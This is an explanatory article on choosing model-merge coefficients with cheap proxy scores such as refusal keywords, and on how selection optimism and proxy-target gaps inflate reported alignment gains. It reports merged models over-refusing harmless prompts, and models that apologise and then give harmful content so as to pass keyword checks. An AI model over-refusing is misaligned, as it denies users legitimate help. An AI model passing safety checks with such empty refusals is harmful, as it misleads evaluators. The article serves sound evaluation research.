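# Choosing merge coefficients on a heuristic proxy score, and telling real gains from tuning to the evaluation

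## What merge coefficients are and what a reported gain is made of

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network behaves. The models in a merge usually began as copies of the same base model. Developers fine-tune each copy, training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, so that one copy becomes good at following instructions, for example, and another at declining dangerous requests. Merging adds together the changes from each copy in chosen proportions, with no further training. The merge coefficients are the numbers that set those proportions.

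Researchers often choose merge coefficients with a sweep, in which they try many settings, score the merge each one produces, and keep the setting with the highest score. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, the score is often something easy to compute, like the share of replies that contain a refusal. Researchers then report the winning score as the result, and it tends to overstate how good the merge is. This is partly because they picked the highest of many noisy scores, which would inflate the result in any field, and partly because the score only approximates what they wanted.

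### Task vectors and linear merging

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They take the weights of a fine-tuned model, subtract the weights of the base model it started from, and call the difference a task vector. If θ_base stands for the base weights and θ_k for the weights of the k-th fine-tuned model, the task vector is

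τ_k = θ_k − θ_base

Adding τ_k to the base gives back the fine-tuned model exactly, and adding half of it gives a model halfway between the two. Subtracting it moves the base away from the behavior learned in fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

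Linear merging does this with several task vectors at once:

θ(λ) = θ_base + Σ_k λ_k τ_k

Each λ_k is a merge coefficient, and λ without a subscript stands for the whole set. Take a helpful fine-tune and a safe fine-tune, with coefficients 1 − λ and λ. The base weights cancel:

θ_base + (1 − λ)(θ_helpful − θ_base) + λ(θ_safe − θ_base) = (1 − λ)θ_helpful + λθ_safe

When the coefficients sum to one, the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models, but they don't have to sum to one. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) ran a search over three models in which the winning coefficients added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the fine-tuning changes instead of averaging them.

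Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch generally doesn't produce a usable model. A shared starting point helps. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that models fine-tuned from one base tend to stay in the same "basin", a region of weight space where the loss (the error that training minimises) stays low along the straight line between them. They also give a bound on the loss of the midpoint between two models, which exceeds the average of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ_1 − θ_2‖², where L caps how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖ is the distance between their weights. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so this maximum excess is usually small. But the bound covers overall loss on some body of data, and alignment researchers tend to care about particular behaviours, which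 a merge can lose while still satisfying the bound.

Some popular methods edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts between the vectors, while DARE drops entries at random and rescales the rest. The experimenter still has to set coefficients with either method.

### Why alignment researchers merge models

The main attraction of merging is that a developer can choose the balance between qualities after training. The standard way to make a model both helpful and harmless is to train it on a mixture of helpful and harmless data, so changing the balance means another training run. With merging, the developer trains one model for each quality and then combines them in the chosen proportions. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, across 12 merging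 methods and three ways of mixing data, and favoured merging. It also lists other uses of merging in alignment: keeping reinforcement learning from over-optimising its reward, transferring abilities between models, and repairing what a model forgets during fine-tuning.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of using a merge to balance rewards, which are automatic scores of a model's outputs. They train one model per reward, all from the same starting weights, then vary λ to interpolate between the models and get a range of trade-offs. Two rewards need only two training runs, however many trade-offs the user wants to examine. The user can choose among them using only inference, by scoring merges at several values of λ on validation examples and keeping the best.

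Merging can also repair safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes an earlier method, SafeMerge, which compares a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned reference layer by layer and reverts only the layers that have drifted from the reference. But merging can damage safety too, and the same paper cites work in which popular recipes turned individually safe models into a badly misaligned one. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a milder case, in which instruction-tuned models are merged back toward their own bases with coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. Their safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fall as the share of the base increases. Anyone who merges for alignment therefore needs a safety score at many values of λ, which is a strong reason to want one that takes little compute.

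### How people set the coefficients

*αTransfer* (Huang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) sorts the search methods into two families. Evaluation-based methods build candidate merges, run them and score them, which takes a lot of computing time. Gradient-based methods train the coefficients step by step to improve a proxy objective, which takes a lot of memory.

An experimenter can use one coefficient for all the task vectors, one per task vector, or one for every layer of every task vector. Finer divisions leave more coefficients to search. For two fine-tunes of a 32-layer model, the three options give 1, 2 and 64 coefficients.

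Default merge coefficients require no search, because the experimenter fixes them without looking at any score. They are usually equal, though MetaGPT makes each coefficient proportional to the squared length of its task vector. A default isn't neutral, even when the weights are equal. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to two safety fine-tunes of a small Gemma model, but the two had very unequal influence because one task vector was four to five times longer than the other in every layer.

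The next method is a grid search. Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 values of a single coefficient, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. In their forgetting experiments on image models, they took the largest coefficient that preserved at least 95% of accuracy on a control task, rather than simply the one with the top score. At the same spacing, two independent coefficients need 441 merges and three need 9,261, so a grid typically has one shared coefficient. *Model-GLUE* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids searching many coefficients at once by merging models in pairs, one after another, with a grid from 0.1 to 0.9 in each round and a small "proxy dataset" to score the candidates.

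Evolutionary search works better with many coefficients. It scores a batch of settings, draws the next batch from near those that scored well, and repeats. Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, each scored on 1,069 maths problems, so the search required generating over a million answers. Zhao and colleagues ran 200 trials.

It takes less compute to score a few merges, fit a curve to the scores, and search the curve. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) does this for eight fine-tunes with coefficients that sum to one. It scores each fine-tune alone and each equal-weight pair, and these 36 merges are exactly enough to determine a quadratic. An ordinary optimiser then finds a peak of the quadratic in under two seconds. An earlier method, MAP, also fits quadratics, but to merges with randomly chosen coefficients. LR-Merge, the method in *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026), predicts a merge's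 outputs instead of its score. It measures how the outputs change as the weights move along each task vector, holds those measurements fixed, and treats the outputs as linear in the coefficients. The search can then compare any number of settings without building or running a merged model, and a new round can start where the last one ended.

Jeong and colleagues timed several of these methods on the same eight fine-tunes, for two base models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that run such models.

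| Way of setting the coefficients | Merges scored | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Grid, one shared coefficient | 21 | about 3 |
| Quadratic through chosen points (SLIM) | 36 | 4 to 5 |
| Quadratics through random points (MAP) | 45 to 135 | 5.5 to 18.5 |
| Evolutionary search | up to 200 | 23 to 27 |

Gradient descent is harder to place in such a table because it never scores a list of candidates. AdaMerging, the best-known example, minimises prediction entropy (roughly, how unsure the model is). Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on 1,000 unlabelled examples. On a large image model with eight tasks, it took 1.7 hours, compared with 11.4 for a 16-point grid, but needed 17.8 gigabytes of memory rather than 2.1. Huang and colleagues propose running the search on a smaller model of the same family and reusing the coefficients on the larger one. For a 4-billion-parameter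 language model, this cut the time for a grid search from 1.12 hours to 0.10, with the same final accuracy.

These savings don't prevent scores from overstating a merge's quality. If anything, they make it easier to compare more settings, and each extra setting adds another chance of getting a high score by luck.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has a helpful fine-tune and a safe fine-tune of the same base model, and merges them with coefficient λ on the safe one and 1 − λ on the helpful one. The experimenter tries λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 merges. The experimenter gives each merge the same 200 harmful requests and scores the replies with a keyword rule, which passes a reply if it contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I can't help with that".

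The best of the 21 merges passes on 152 prompts, or 76%. The default merge, with λ = 0.5, passes on 142, or 71%. The experimenter reports a gain of 5 percentage points.

That gain depends on ten prompts. Its size would not be unusual in the literature. Yang and colleagues, for example, report that their merging method beats earlier ones by 1% to 3%. An error of a few points is therefore enough to create or erase a typical gain.

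The experimenter used the same 200 prompts to decide which λ to keep (selection prompts) and to produce the published scores (reporting prompts). The keyword rule gives only a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the target, which here is a model that declines harmful requests and stays useful for everything else. This proxy score is a heuristic score because it comes from a simple rule, not from human labels or a reward model trained on them.

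### Three parts of a reported gain

Three different gains are hiding behind the 5 points. The measured proxy gain is what the experimenter saw, 76 minus 71. The true proxy gain is the difference that the same keyword rule would show between the same two merges over an unlimited supply of fresh prompts of the same kind. The target gain is the improvement in what the experimenter cares about, in points on a comparable scale. They fit together like this:

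measured proxy gain = target gain + (true proxy gain − target gain) + (measured proxy gain − true proxy gain)

This identity holds for any experiment because everything on the right-hand side except the measured gain cancels. It is useful because the two bracketed terms have different causes and need different remedies.

Suppose that over thousands of fresh prompts the winner would pass 73% of the time and the default 71%, a true proxy gain of 2 points. Suppose also that careful graders, reading replies to both harmful and harmless requests, would find an improvement of 1 point. The reported gain of 5 points then splits into 1 point of improvement the graders would find, 1 point of proxy gain they would not, and 3 points that would not hold up on fresh prompts. If the graders instead found the winner 2 points worse, the split would be −2 + 4 + 3, and the sweep would have produced a worse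 model despite the higher score.

The first bracket is the proxy-target gap. Rame and colleagues use separate symbols for the proxy reward available in training and the user's actual reward, and they call the mismatch reward misspecification. Choudhary and colleagues' merges show how wide the gap can get. One of their two fine-tunes had learned to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and the other to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. Their merges still refused 81% to 85% of the attacks, close to the refusal specialist's 88%. But accuracy at grading harm fell from the other specialist's 77% to 12.9% at best, and to below 1% for two of the four merging methods. The merge with the highest refusal rate also turned away 27% of harmless prompts, where the original model turned away 7%. Someone scoring a sweep only on refusals would have counted that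 merge as a success and missed both problems. The experiment covered one small model and one pair of fine-tunes, with no coefficient search, so it gives little evidence of how common such gaps are.

The second bracket combines sampling error and selection optimism. Any score on 200 prompts has some sampling error, which can raise or lower it, because another 200 prompts would have given a slightly different score. The winner's score also tends to be too high, because it won partly by being good and partly because these particular prompts happened to suit it. Selection optimism is the expected excess of the winner's score on the selection prompts over its score on fresh prompts of the same kind. The default merge has none, since nobody chose it for its score. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, the second bracket therefore equals the selection optimism, but in a single experiment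 it also includes the sampling error in both merges' scores.

Fresh prompts remove selection optimism. If the experimenter freezes λ and then scores both the winner and the default on prompts not used to choose it, the winner's luck doesn't carry over. The proxy-target gap remains, because the keyword rule makes the same kind of mistake on new prompts.

Rerunning with new seeds addresses the ordinary error by showing how far the gain moves when only chance has changed. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, a search or the sampling of answers. Reruns can't replace fresh prompts, though. If you pick the winner and report its score on the same 200 prompts in every rerun, each result will be too high on average, and averaging them won't correct that.

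The safeguard against the proxy-target gap is an external evaluator, meaning a person, model or group that scores the chosen merge and whose scores had no role in choosing it. The evaluator should read replies to fresh prompts, both harmful and harmless. On the selection prompts, luck that helped the merge get chosen could also raise the evaluator's score, since a refusal that the model produced by chance will often look like a good answer to a human reader too.

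## Choosing a heuristic score and testing what it measures

Fresh prompts don't close the gap between the proxy and the target, so the experimenter has to deal with it earlier, when choosing the score. A merge can raise any commonly used heuristic score without improving at what the experimenter cares about. Some of these scores still have a good record, and an experimenter can test one on a handful of merges before relying on it for a whole sweep.

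### Refusal keywords

The simplest score is a keyword rule. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in language models, tested one that uses a list of 31 stock phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI".

A merged model can raise this score by apologising and then complying. If a reply opens with "I'm sorry, but this is dangerous" and then gives the instructions, the keyword rule counts it as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge instead of keywords, calls this "safety-washed compliance" and counts it as compliance, because the user can still read the harmful material. Keyword rules can also miss refusals that hedge and lecture without ever answering, since these may contain none of the listed phrases. The paper counts such replies as refusals because they give the user nothing to act on.

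Three studies from 2026 compared keyword rules and trained classifiers with human labels. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used 200 replies from 32 models. *Beyond a Single Direction* used replies to 50 harmful instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test for over-refusal, excluding those on which its annotators disagreed. The table gives the share of replies on which each method matched the human label and, where reported, Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

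| Study | Keyword rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% (κ 0.54) | κ 0.80 |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | 86% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% (κ 0.80) | 96.3% (κ 0.93) |

The classifier did better each time, but the size of the keyword rule's error varied a lot. In the first two studies, nearly all of that error came from missed refusals. The 31-phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals, while 93% of the replies it flagged were refusals. The rule in *Beyond a Single Direction* caught only 36% of refusals and never flagged a compliant reply. Replies that apologized and then complied were therefore rare in these samples. They may be more common in a merge chosen by a sweep, because nobody had selected these models for a high keyword score. A sweep picks the merge the rule scores highest, so if one setting produces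 many such replies, the sweep will tend to select it.

Classifiers and model judges also make mistakes, often in the same direction. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two model judges that agreed with each other matched a human reader on 81 of 89 replies, from a sample deliberately weighted towards hard cases. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled as a refusal a reply that the human labelled as compliance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found the same bias in a panel of three judges, which matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies. The panel called the other five replies refusals, and the three human labellers had split two to one on each. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports a higher figure, 95 correct out of 100.

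Most of the difficulty in judging refusals comes from partial ones. Annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reached 95.8% agreement overall but only 48.6% on partial refusals, which made up about a tenth of the sample. The overall figure is high mainly because 86% of the replies were plain refusals. A merge of a helpful model and a cautious one might well produce more partial refusals than either parent, and then agreement figures from ordinary models would overstate the judge's reliability.

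### Refusal rates and over-refusal

Even with a perfect detector, the refusal rate on harmful prompts would be a poor score by itself, since a model that refuses everything gets 100%. A merge can become too prone to refusing without anyone intending it, as Choudhary and colleagues' did when it refused 27% of harmless prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested their harmlessness experts, which are models fine-tuned on safety data, on both risky and harmless prompts. SaladBench uses risky prompts, and its score is the share of replies that a judge model rates safe. OR-Bench uses harmless prompts that models tend to refuse because they sound dangerous. A higher OR-Bench score must mean that the model refused fewer harmless prompts, because although the paper calls it a "refusal score", it also states that higher is better for every result it reports.

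Safety training raised the Mistral model's safety score on SaladBench from 78.07 to 85.43 but lowered its OR-Bench score from 74.68 to 69.54. The model therefore refused about five more harmless prompts in every hundred. Safety training raised both of Llama-3's scores, from 91.16 to 92.36 on SaladBench and from 26.97 to 27.92 on OR-Bench.

Among the merges, the relationship between the safety score and the OR-Bench score varies with the base model and how the fine-tunes were trained. Yang and colleagues give both scores for 13 merges, each made with a different method, in four settings: two base models, with fine-tunes trained either separately or one after another. For Llama-3 with sequentially trained fine-tunes, the correlation calculated from their figures is −0.87. The merge with the highest safety score, 91.27, answered only 29% of the harmless prompts, while the one with the lowest,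 85.76, answered 86%. Dropping the most extreme merge barely changes the correlation. For Llama-3 with separately trained fine-tunes, the correlation is −0.55. For Mistral, it is −0.11 with separate training and +0.76 with sequential training, where safer merges tended to answer more harmless prompts.

These merges differ in method as well as coefficients, so they aren't strictly a sweep. But the correlation went from strongly negative to strongly positive even though the two scores and the 13 methods stayed the same. An experimenter can't assume that a refusal score will behave the same way on a new base model.

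### Answer length and benchmark averages

Some experimenters use the average number of words or tokens in a reply as a rough measure of helpfulness, assuming that a model that explains its answers is more useful than one that replies in a single line. But a merged model can also raise this average by padding its replies, repeating the question or adding disclaimers. A broken merge that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit can get the highest score of all. Length is therefore more useful for spotting problems than as a score to maximise. A sudden jump or drop between neighbouring coefficients is a good reason to read some of the replies.

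Averaging each candidate's scores on several public benchmarks looks more respectable, since other people use each test. The mean can still rise when the component that matters gets worse, if another improves enough. Yang and colleagues, for example, score harmlessness as the mean of SaladBench and OR-Bench. Merging the sequentially trained Llama-3 fine-tunes with DARE raised this mean from 59.07 for the original model to 85.76, a relative gain of 45%. The whole gain came from answering harmless prompts more often. The safety score fell from 91.16 to 85.76, so unsafe replies rose from about 9% of the total to about 14%.

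That merge may still be the better model for many uses, because the original refused nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts. But an equal-weight mean gives one unsafe reply the same weight as one refused harmless request, and few people would choose that weighting. The mean also depends mostly on whichever benchmark varies most. Across those 13 merges, the OR-Bench score ranged over 58 points and the safety score over less than six, so ranking merges by the mean came close to ranking them by OR-Bench alone.

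### Entropy, agreement and similarity to the experts

The remaining scores need no labels or list of phrases. Researchers developed most of them for image models or models that take both images and text, and the evidence for them comes mainly from those models.

AdaMerging uses prediction entropy. For an input x, the merged model assigns a probability p_c to each possible class c, and the entropy is

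H(x) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99/1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. AdaMerging adjusts the coefficients to lower the average entropy over unlabelled inputs, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. But a classifier that puts every image in the same class with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, and so does a language model that is certain of every word of one fixed refusal.

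de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, tested the entropy objective on standard image-classification tasks. With a small model and eight tasks, AdaMerging reached 84.2% accuracy, against 71.1% for plain task arithmetic with a coefficient chosen on labelled data. AdaMerging tunes more coefficients, so entropy can't take all the credit, but minimising it clearly didn't lead to a degenerate model. The objective only applies where the model chooses among categories.

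Another approach compares the answers that candidate merges give. In *AdaMMS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) merge pairs of models that handle images and text, using a single coefficient. They generate answers to 100 unlabelled inputs at each value from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, count how many answers differ from those at the neighbouring values, and keep the coefficient with the fewest differences. They argue that performance rises and falls smoothly as the coefficient increases, so a small step near the peak changes little.

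On three benchmarks where Du and colleagues compared the chosen coefficient with every alternative, it came within about half a point of the best. But merges can agree with their neighbours and still give bad answers. If three neighbouring merges all refuse every request in the same words, they agree perfectly. The method also can't select the ends of the range, which have only one neighbour, and on one benchmark of reading text in images the unmerged model scored 86.0 while the chosen merge scored 85.5. Du and colleagues also had to limit the range by hand, because merges with coefficients of at least 0.7 often could no longer produce sensible language.

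The Task Alignment Proxy, which de Jorge and colleagues introduce, compares a merge with the expert models it came from. Run an image from task t through the merged model and through the expert for that task, and measure the distance between the two sets of internal features (the numbers that the network computes from the image before giving an answer). Average over N images, then over the T tasks:

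TAP(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t (1/N) Σ_i ‖f(x_i; θ) − f(x_i; θ_t)‖

Here f gives the features, θ is the merged weights, and θ_t is the expert's weights. A lower score is better, and 128 unlabelled images per task are enough.

The proxy tracked real performance closely. For six merging methods on image classification, de Jorge and colleagues chose settings once with the proxy and once with labelled validation data. For each method, the two choices gave test accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, averaged over models and numbers of tasks. The proxy also tracked performance in two harder cases, one of which was labelling laser scans of streets. There, a proper evaluation meant training a new output stage for every candidate, which took more than 30 GPU-hours each time, while the proxy took about seven minutes. Replacing entropy with the proxy inside AdaMerging made results 3.5 points worse on the small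 model with eight tasks and 2.8 points better on a large model with twenty.

The proxy succeeded under favourable conditions, because the experts averaged 93% accuracy on their tasks and a merge that behaved like them was bound to be good. A safety expert is often worse to imitate. If it over-refuses, as Yang and colleagues' Mistral expert did, a merge can improve its proxy score by copying the expert's features on harmless requests, including those that make it refuse.

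*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which introduces AlignMerge, also uses internal features, but without an expert to compare against. Its Alignment Quality Index measures how tightly the model's features for safe and unsafe prompts cluster and how far apart the two clusters lie. A model could separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly and still answer the unsafe ones. The paper reports that its merges improved on the index, on toxicity and on ratings from a model judge. The toxicity and judge results are stronger evidence, because the index was part of what the method optimised.

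### How much of a proxy gain reaches the target

If a score tracks the target imperfectly, how much of a gain on it should an experimenter expect to keep? Treat the candidates in a sweep as draws from a population of possible merges. Each has a true proxy score P, free of sampling error, and a target score T. Write μ_P and μ_T for the averages of these scores across merges, σ_P and σ_T for their standard deviations, and r for their correlation. Now split T into a part that follows P in a straight line and a remainder e:

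T = μ_T + b(P − μ_P) + e

Choosing b = Cov(T, P)/Var(P) makes e uncorrelated with P. The covariance equals r σ_T σ_P, so b = r(σ_T/σ_P). If P and T are jointly normal, then e is also independent of P, and its average is zero whatever the proxy score. The remainders of the winner and the default therefore cancel on average, which leaves

expected target gain = r(σ_T/σ_P) × true proxy gain

With r = 0.5 and equal spreads, a true proxy gain of 4 points gives an expected target gain of 2 points, leaving an expected proxy-target gap of 2 points. The input has to be the true proxy gain because the formula doesn't correct for selection optimism.

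The ratio of spreads matters as much as the correlation. If r is 0.9 but the target varies only a quarter as much as the proxy, a 4-point proxy gain predicts a target gain of only 0.9 points. The formula also gives only an average. Suppose the proxy gain is still 4 points, both standard deviations are 3 points, r is 0.5, and the remainders of the winner and the default are independent. The target gain then varies around 2 points with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the winner is worse than the default about 29% of the time.

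Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested a closely related formula on texts that several people had rated. They gradually shifted weight towards texts with high proxy scores and tracked the average human rating. For a gentle shift, their first-order prediction of the rise in that rating is r × σ_T × the rise in the proxy measured in standard deviations, which is the same formula in other units. With the original proxy, whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61, a fixed amount of shifting raised the human rating by 0.216. After they added enough noise to the proxy to cut the correlation to 0.26, the same amount raised it by 0.097.

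They also ran a control that people experimenting with merges could copy. They shuffled the proxy scores among the texts, which kept the distribution of scores exactly the same but broke the link between each score and its text. The gain fell to zero. A rival prediction, based only on how much the scores varied and how reliable the ratings were, was still for a large gain, about the same as for the unshuffled proxy. A score can therefore vary widely across candidates and be perfectly repeatable, yet be useless for choosing among them.

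Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only for gentle selection and warn against extrapolating to harsher selection. Two proxies with the same correlation can give different gains as selection gets harsher, because the gains then depend on the quality of the top-scoring items. For nearly all of the paper's data, even picking the better of two candidates is harsher than the selection they checked, and a sweep that keeps one merge out of 21 is much harsher still.

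### Correlation across merges

The r in the formula describes merges, while the agreement figures for keyword rules and judges describe single answers, and a high value of one doesn't guarantee a high value of the other. In an example with invented numbers, three merges with rising shares of a safe fine-tune are each tested on 100 harmful prompts.

| | Merge A | Merge B | Merge C |
|---|---|---|---|
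| Refusals according to people | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Refusals the keyword rule misses | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Keyword score | 68 | 65 | 62 |

The rule agrees with people on 93% of the answers, but it ranks the merges in exactly the reverse of the correct order (r = −1). The safer merges phrase their refusals less directly, so the rule misses more of them.

A proxy that misses many refusals can still rank merges correctly. The 31-phrase list caught only 56% of refusals, but if it caught 56% in every merge and raised no false alarms, it would rank the merges perfectly. Its scores would vary less than the true refusal rates, so a 4-point rise in the proxy score would correspond to a rise of about 7 points in the true rate. The proxy's errors are mainly a problem when their rate changes with the coefficients, because that can lead to choosing the wrong merge.

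Errors are most likely to change at extreme coefficients. Du and colleagues found merges at 0.7 and above that had stopped producing coherent language. Such a merge gives an attacker no usable instructions, and some safety scores will count that as a success. Extreme settings can also mislead a check on the score. If two of eight merges are broken and rank last on both the proxy and the human labels, the correlation can be high even though the proxy ranks the other six at random. It's worth recalculating the correlation without the merges that nobody would deploy.

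### Testing a score before the sweep

To estimate r, the experimenter needs target labels for several merges. Five to ten are enough for a useful check if they cover the range, including both ends and the default merge. The experimenter generates answers from each merge to the same prompts, takes a random sample of the answers, shuffles them together and has people label them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* offers a good arrangement to copy: its annotator saw the request, the reply and a written rubric, but not the model's name or the judges' verdict. With eight merges, 100 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, the experimenter needs 1,200 labels, which take about ten hours at 30 seconds each.

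The rubric should specify in advance how to classify borderline replies. The rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* are a reasonable start. They count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic reply that omits the dangerous specifics as a refusal.

The next step is to calculate one human score and one proxy score for each merge, plot them against each other and compute their correlation, r. The proxy takes little compute, so it's better to calculate it on a larger, separate set of prompts. If both scores come from the same answers, a chance refusal raises both and makes the correlation look stronger than it is.

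Eight points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. An observed r of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.9 at the usual 95% level, and an observed 0.9 with anything from about 0.5 to 0.98. These ranges are rough because neighbouring merges resemble each other. Sampling error in the labels adds more uncertainty. A refusal rate of 70% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.6 points, which may be larger than the differences between merges. A check of this size can expose a bad score, but it can't justify multiplying a published gain by an exact factor. The shuffled control also helps here. Randomly reassigning the eight proxy scores to the merges many times shows how often chance alone gives a correlation as high as the observed one.

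The disagreements between the rule and the people are often more informative than the agreement coefficient, so it helps to group the disputed answers by merge and read them. If missed refusals are equally common in every merge, the rule may be usable as it stands. If apologies followed by compliance become common above, for example, λ = 0.7, the experimenter can limit the range, change the phrase list or switch to a classifier. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI applications, advises fitting the phrase list to the application. For a sweep, that means fitting it to replies from across the range, not only from the original models.

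Finally, it helps to add a second score that gets worse when the first one rises for the wrong reason. For refusal scores, the natural choice is a set of benign prompts, preferably ones that sound dangerous, since over-refusal shows up there first. Ilharco and colleagues' rule of keeping 95% of accuracy on a control task can be adapted by setting a minimum share of benign prompts that a merge must answer, then maximising the safety score among the merges that meet it. Unlike averaging the two scores, this doesn't let a large gain on one offset a loss on the other. The evaluation should also check that the benign replies actually help, because if it counted only stock refusals, a merge could pass by giving polite but empty replies.

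### Reward models and human labels

Reward models and human labels are proxies too. A reward model is trained on human judgements, so it inherits the mistakes in those judgements and makes new ones on answers unlike its training data. People disagree, and they answer only the question in the rubric. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* had only one person's labels for 100 replies as its human standard, so that standard also reflects that person's habits. Choi and colleagues treat the average of several ratings as their working target, without calling it the truth.

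Reward models and human graders are stronger proxies than keyword rules because they respond to the content of the whole answer. If an answer apologizes and then gives working instructions, a person will see the instructions and a good reward model can learn to detect them, but a keyword rule can't, however many phrases it lists. People can also apply a rubric written for the experiment, such as "safe and still useful to a nurse", which no general-purpose score measures. Selection can still inflate the scores from either method. If a reward model or a panel of graders is used to choose the coefficients, its scores become the proxy for that sweep, and other judges have to score the final merge.

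Most teams can't afford to have people label every candidate in a large sweep, so they search with a heuristic score and have people check it on a few merges. For model judges, *Measuring What Matters* points to the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical method for deciding whether a model's labels can replace human ones. The test is worth running on answers from the merges themselves, because a judge that labels ordinary models' answers well may not have seen replies that are half helpful and half evasive.

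## Calculating how much a sweep inflates its best score

Before running a sweep, an experimenter can calculate roughly how much selection optimism will inflate its best score, and can estimate the inflation afterwards from the saved scores. In the running example of 21 merges and 200 prompts, this inflation could account for the whole 5-point gain.

### Why the highest score is too high

Write s_k for merge k's score on the selection prompts, and P_k for its true proxy score. Then

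s_k = P_k + ε_k

where ε_k is the noise that comes from using these particular prompts. The noise averages zero for each merge, so each score is unbiased on its own. The winner's score is biased, because a merge is more likely to win if its noise happens to be positive.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in business decisions, where a manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let w be the winner and b the merge with the highest true score. Then

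s_w − P_w ≥ s_w − P_b ≥ s_b − P_b

The first inequality holds because no merge has a true score above P_b, and the second because no merge has a measured score above s_w. The right-hand side averages zero, since b doesn't depend on which prompts the experimenter uses. So on average, the winner's measured score is at least as high as its true score. The proof works for any unbiased scores, whether or not their noise is independent or normally distributed, but it doesn't give the size of the bias.

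To get a size, suppose that K merges are equally good and that their noise is independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The selection optimism is then the average of the largest noise term:

E[max ε_k] = m_K σ

Here m_K is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two merges, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 1.89 for 21.

There is also a simple upper bound. For any positive number t,

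exp(t E[max ε_k]) ≤ E[exp(t max ε_k)] ≤ Σ_k E[exp(t ε_k)] = K exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step uses the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all K terms. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max ε_k] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). For 21 merges this bound is 2.47σ, about 30% above the exact figure of 1.89σ. Unlike the exact figure, it holds even when the noise is correlated or some merges are better than others.

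### The running example

If a merge passes a share p of prompts, its score on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 70% pass rate on 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.24 percentage points. If all 21 merges were equally good and their noise were independent, the winner would beat the default merge by 1.89 × 3.24, or about 6.1 points, on average. About 61% of such sweeps would show a gain of 5 points or more.

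The noise is correlated across merges, though, because they all answer the same prompts. If those 200 prompts are easy, all 21 scores go up together and the gap between the winner and the default stays the same. Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Winning by Peeking* that a search can exploit only noise that differs between candidates. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two estimates always err together, it is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears.

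Write ρ for the share of the noise variance that all merges have in common. The optimism for equally good merges becomes

m_K σ√(1 − ρ)

If 80% of the variance is shared, the average gain falls from 6.1 points to about 2.7. Equally good merges would then produce a gain of 5 points or more in about 8% of sweeps. The reported 5-point gain could therefore occur without any real improvement, although with this much shared noise it would take some luck.

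The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of merges, assuming they are all equally good and were fixed before the sweep. The last column gives the upper bound, calculated with the full standard error of 3.2 points.

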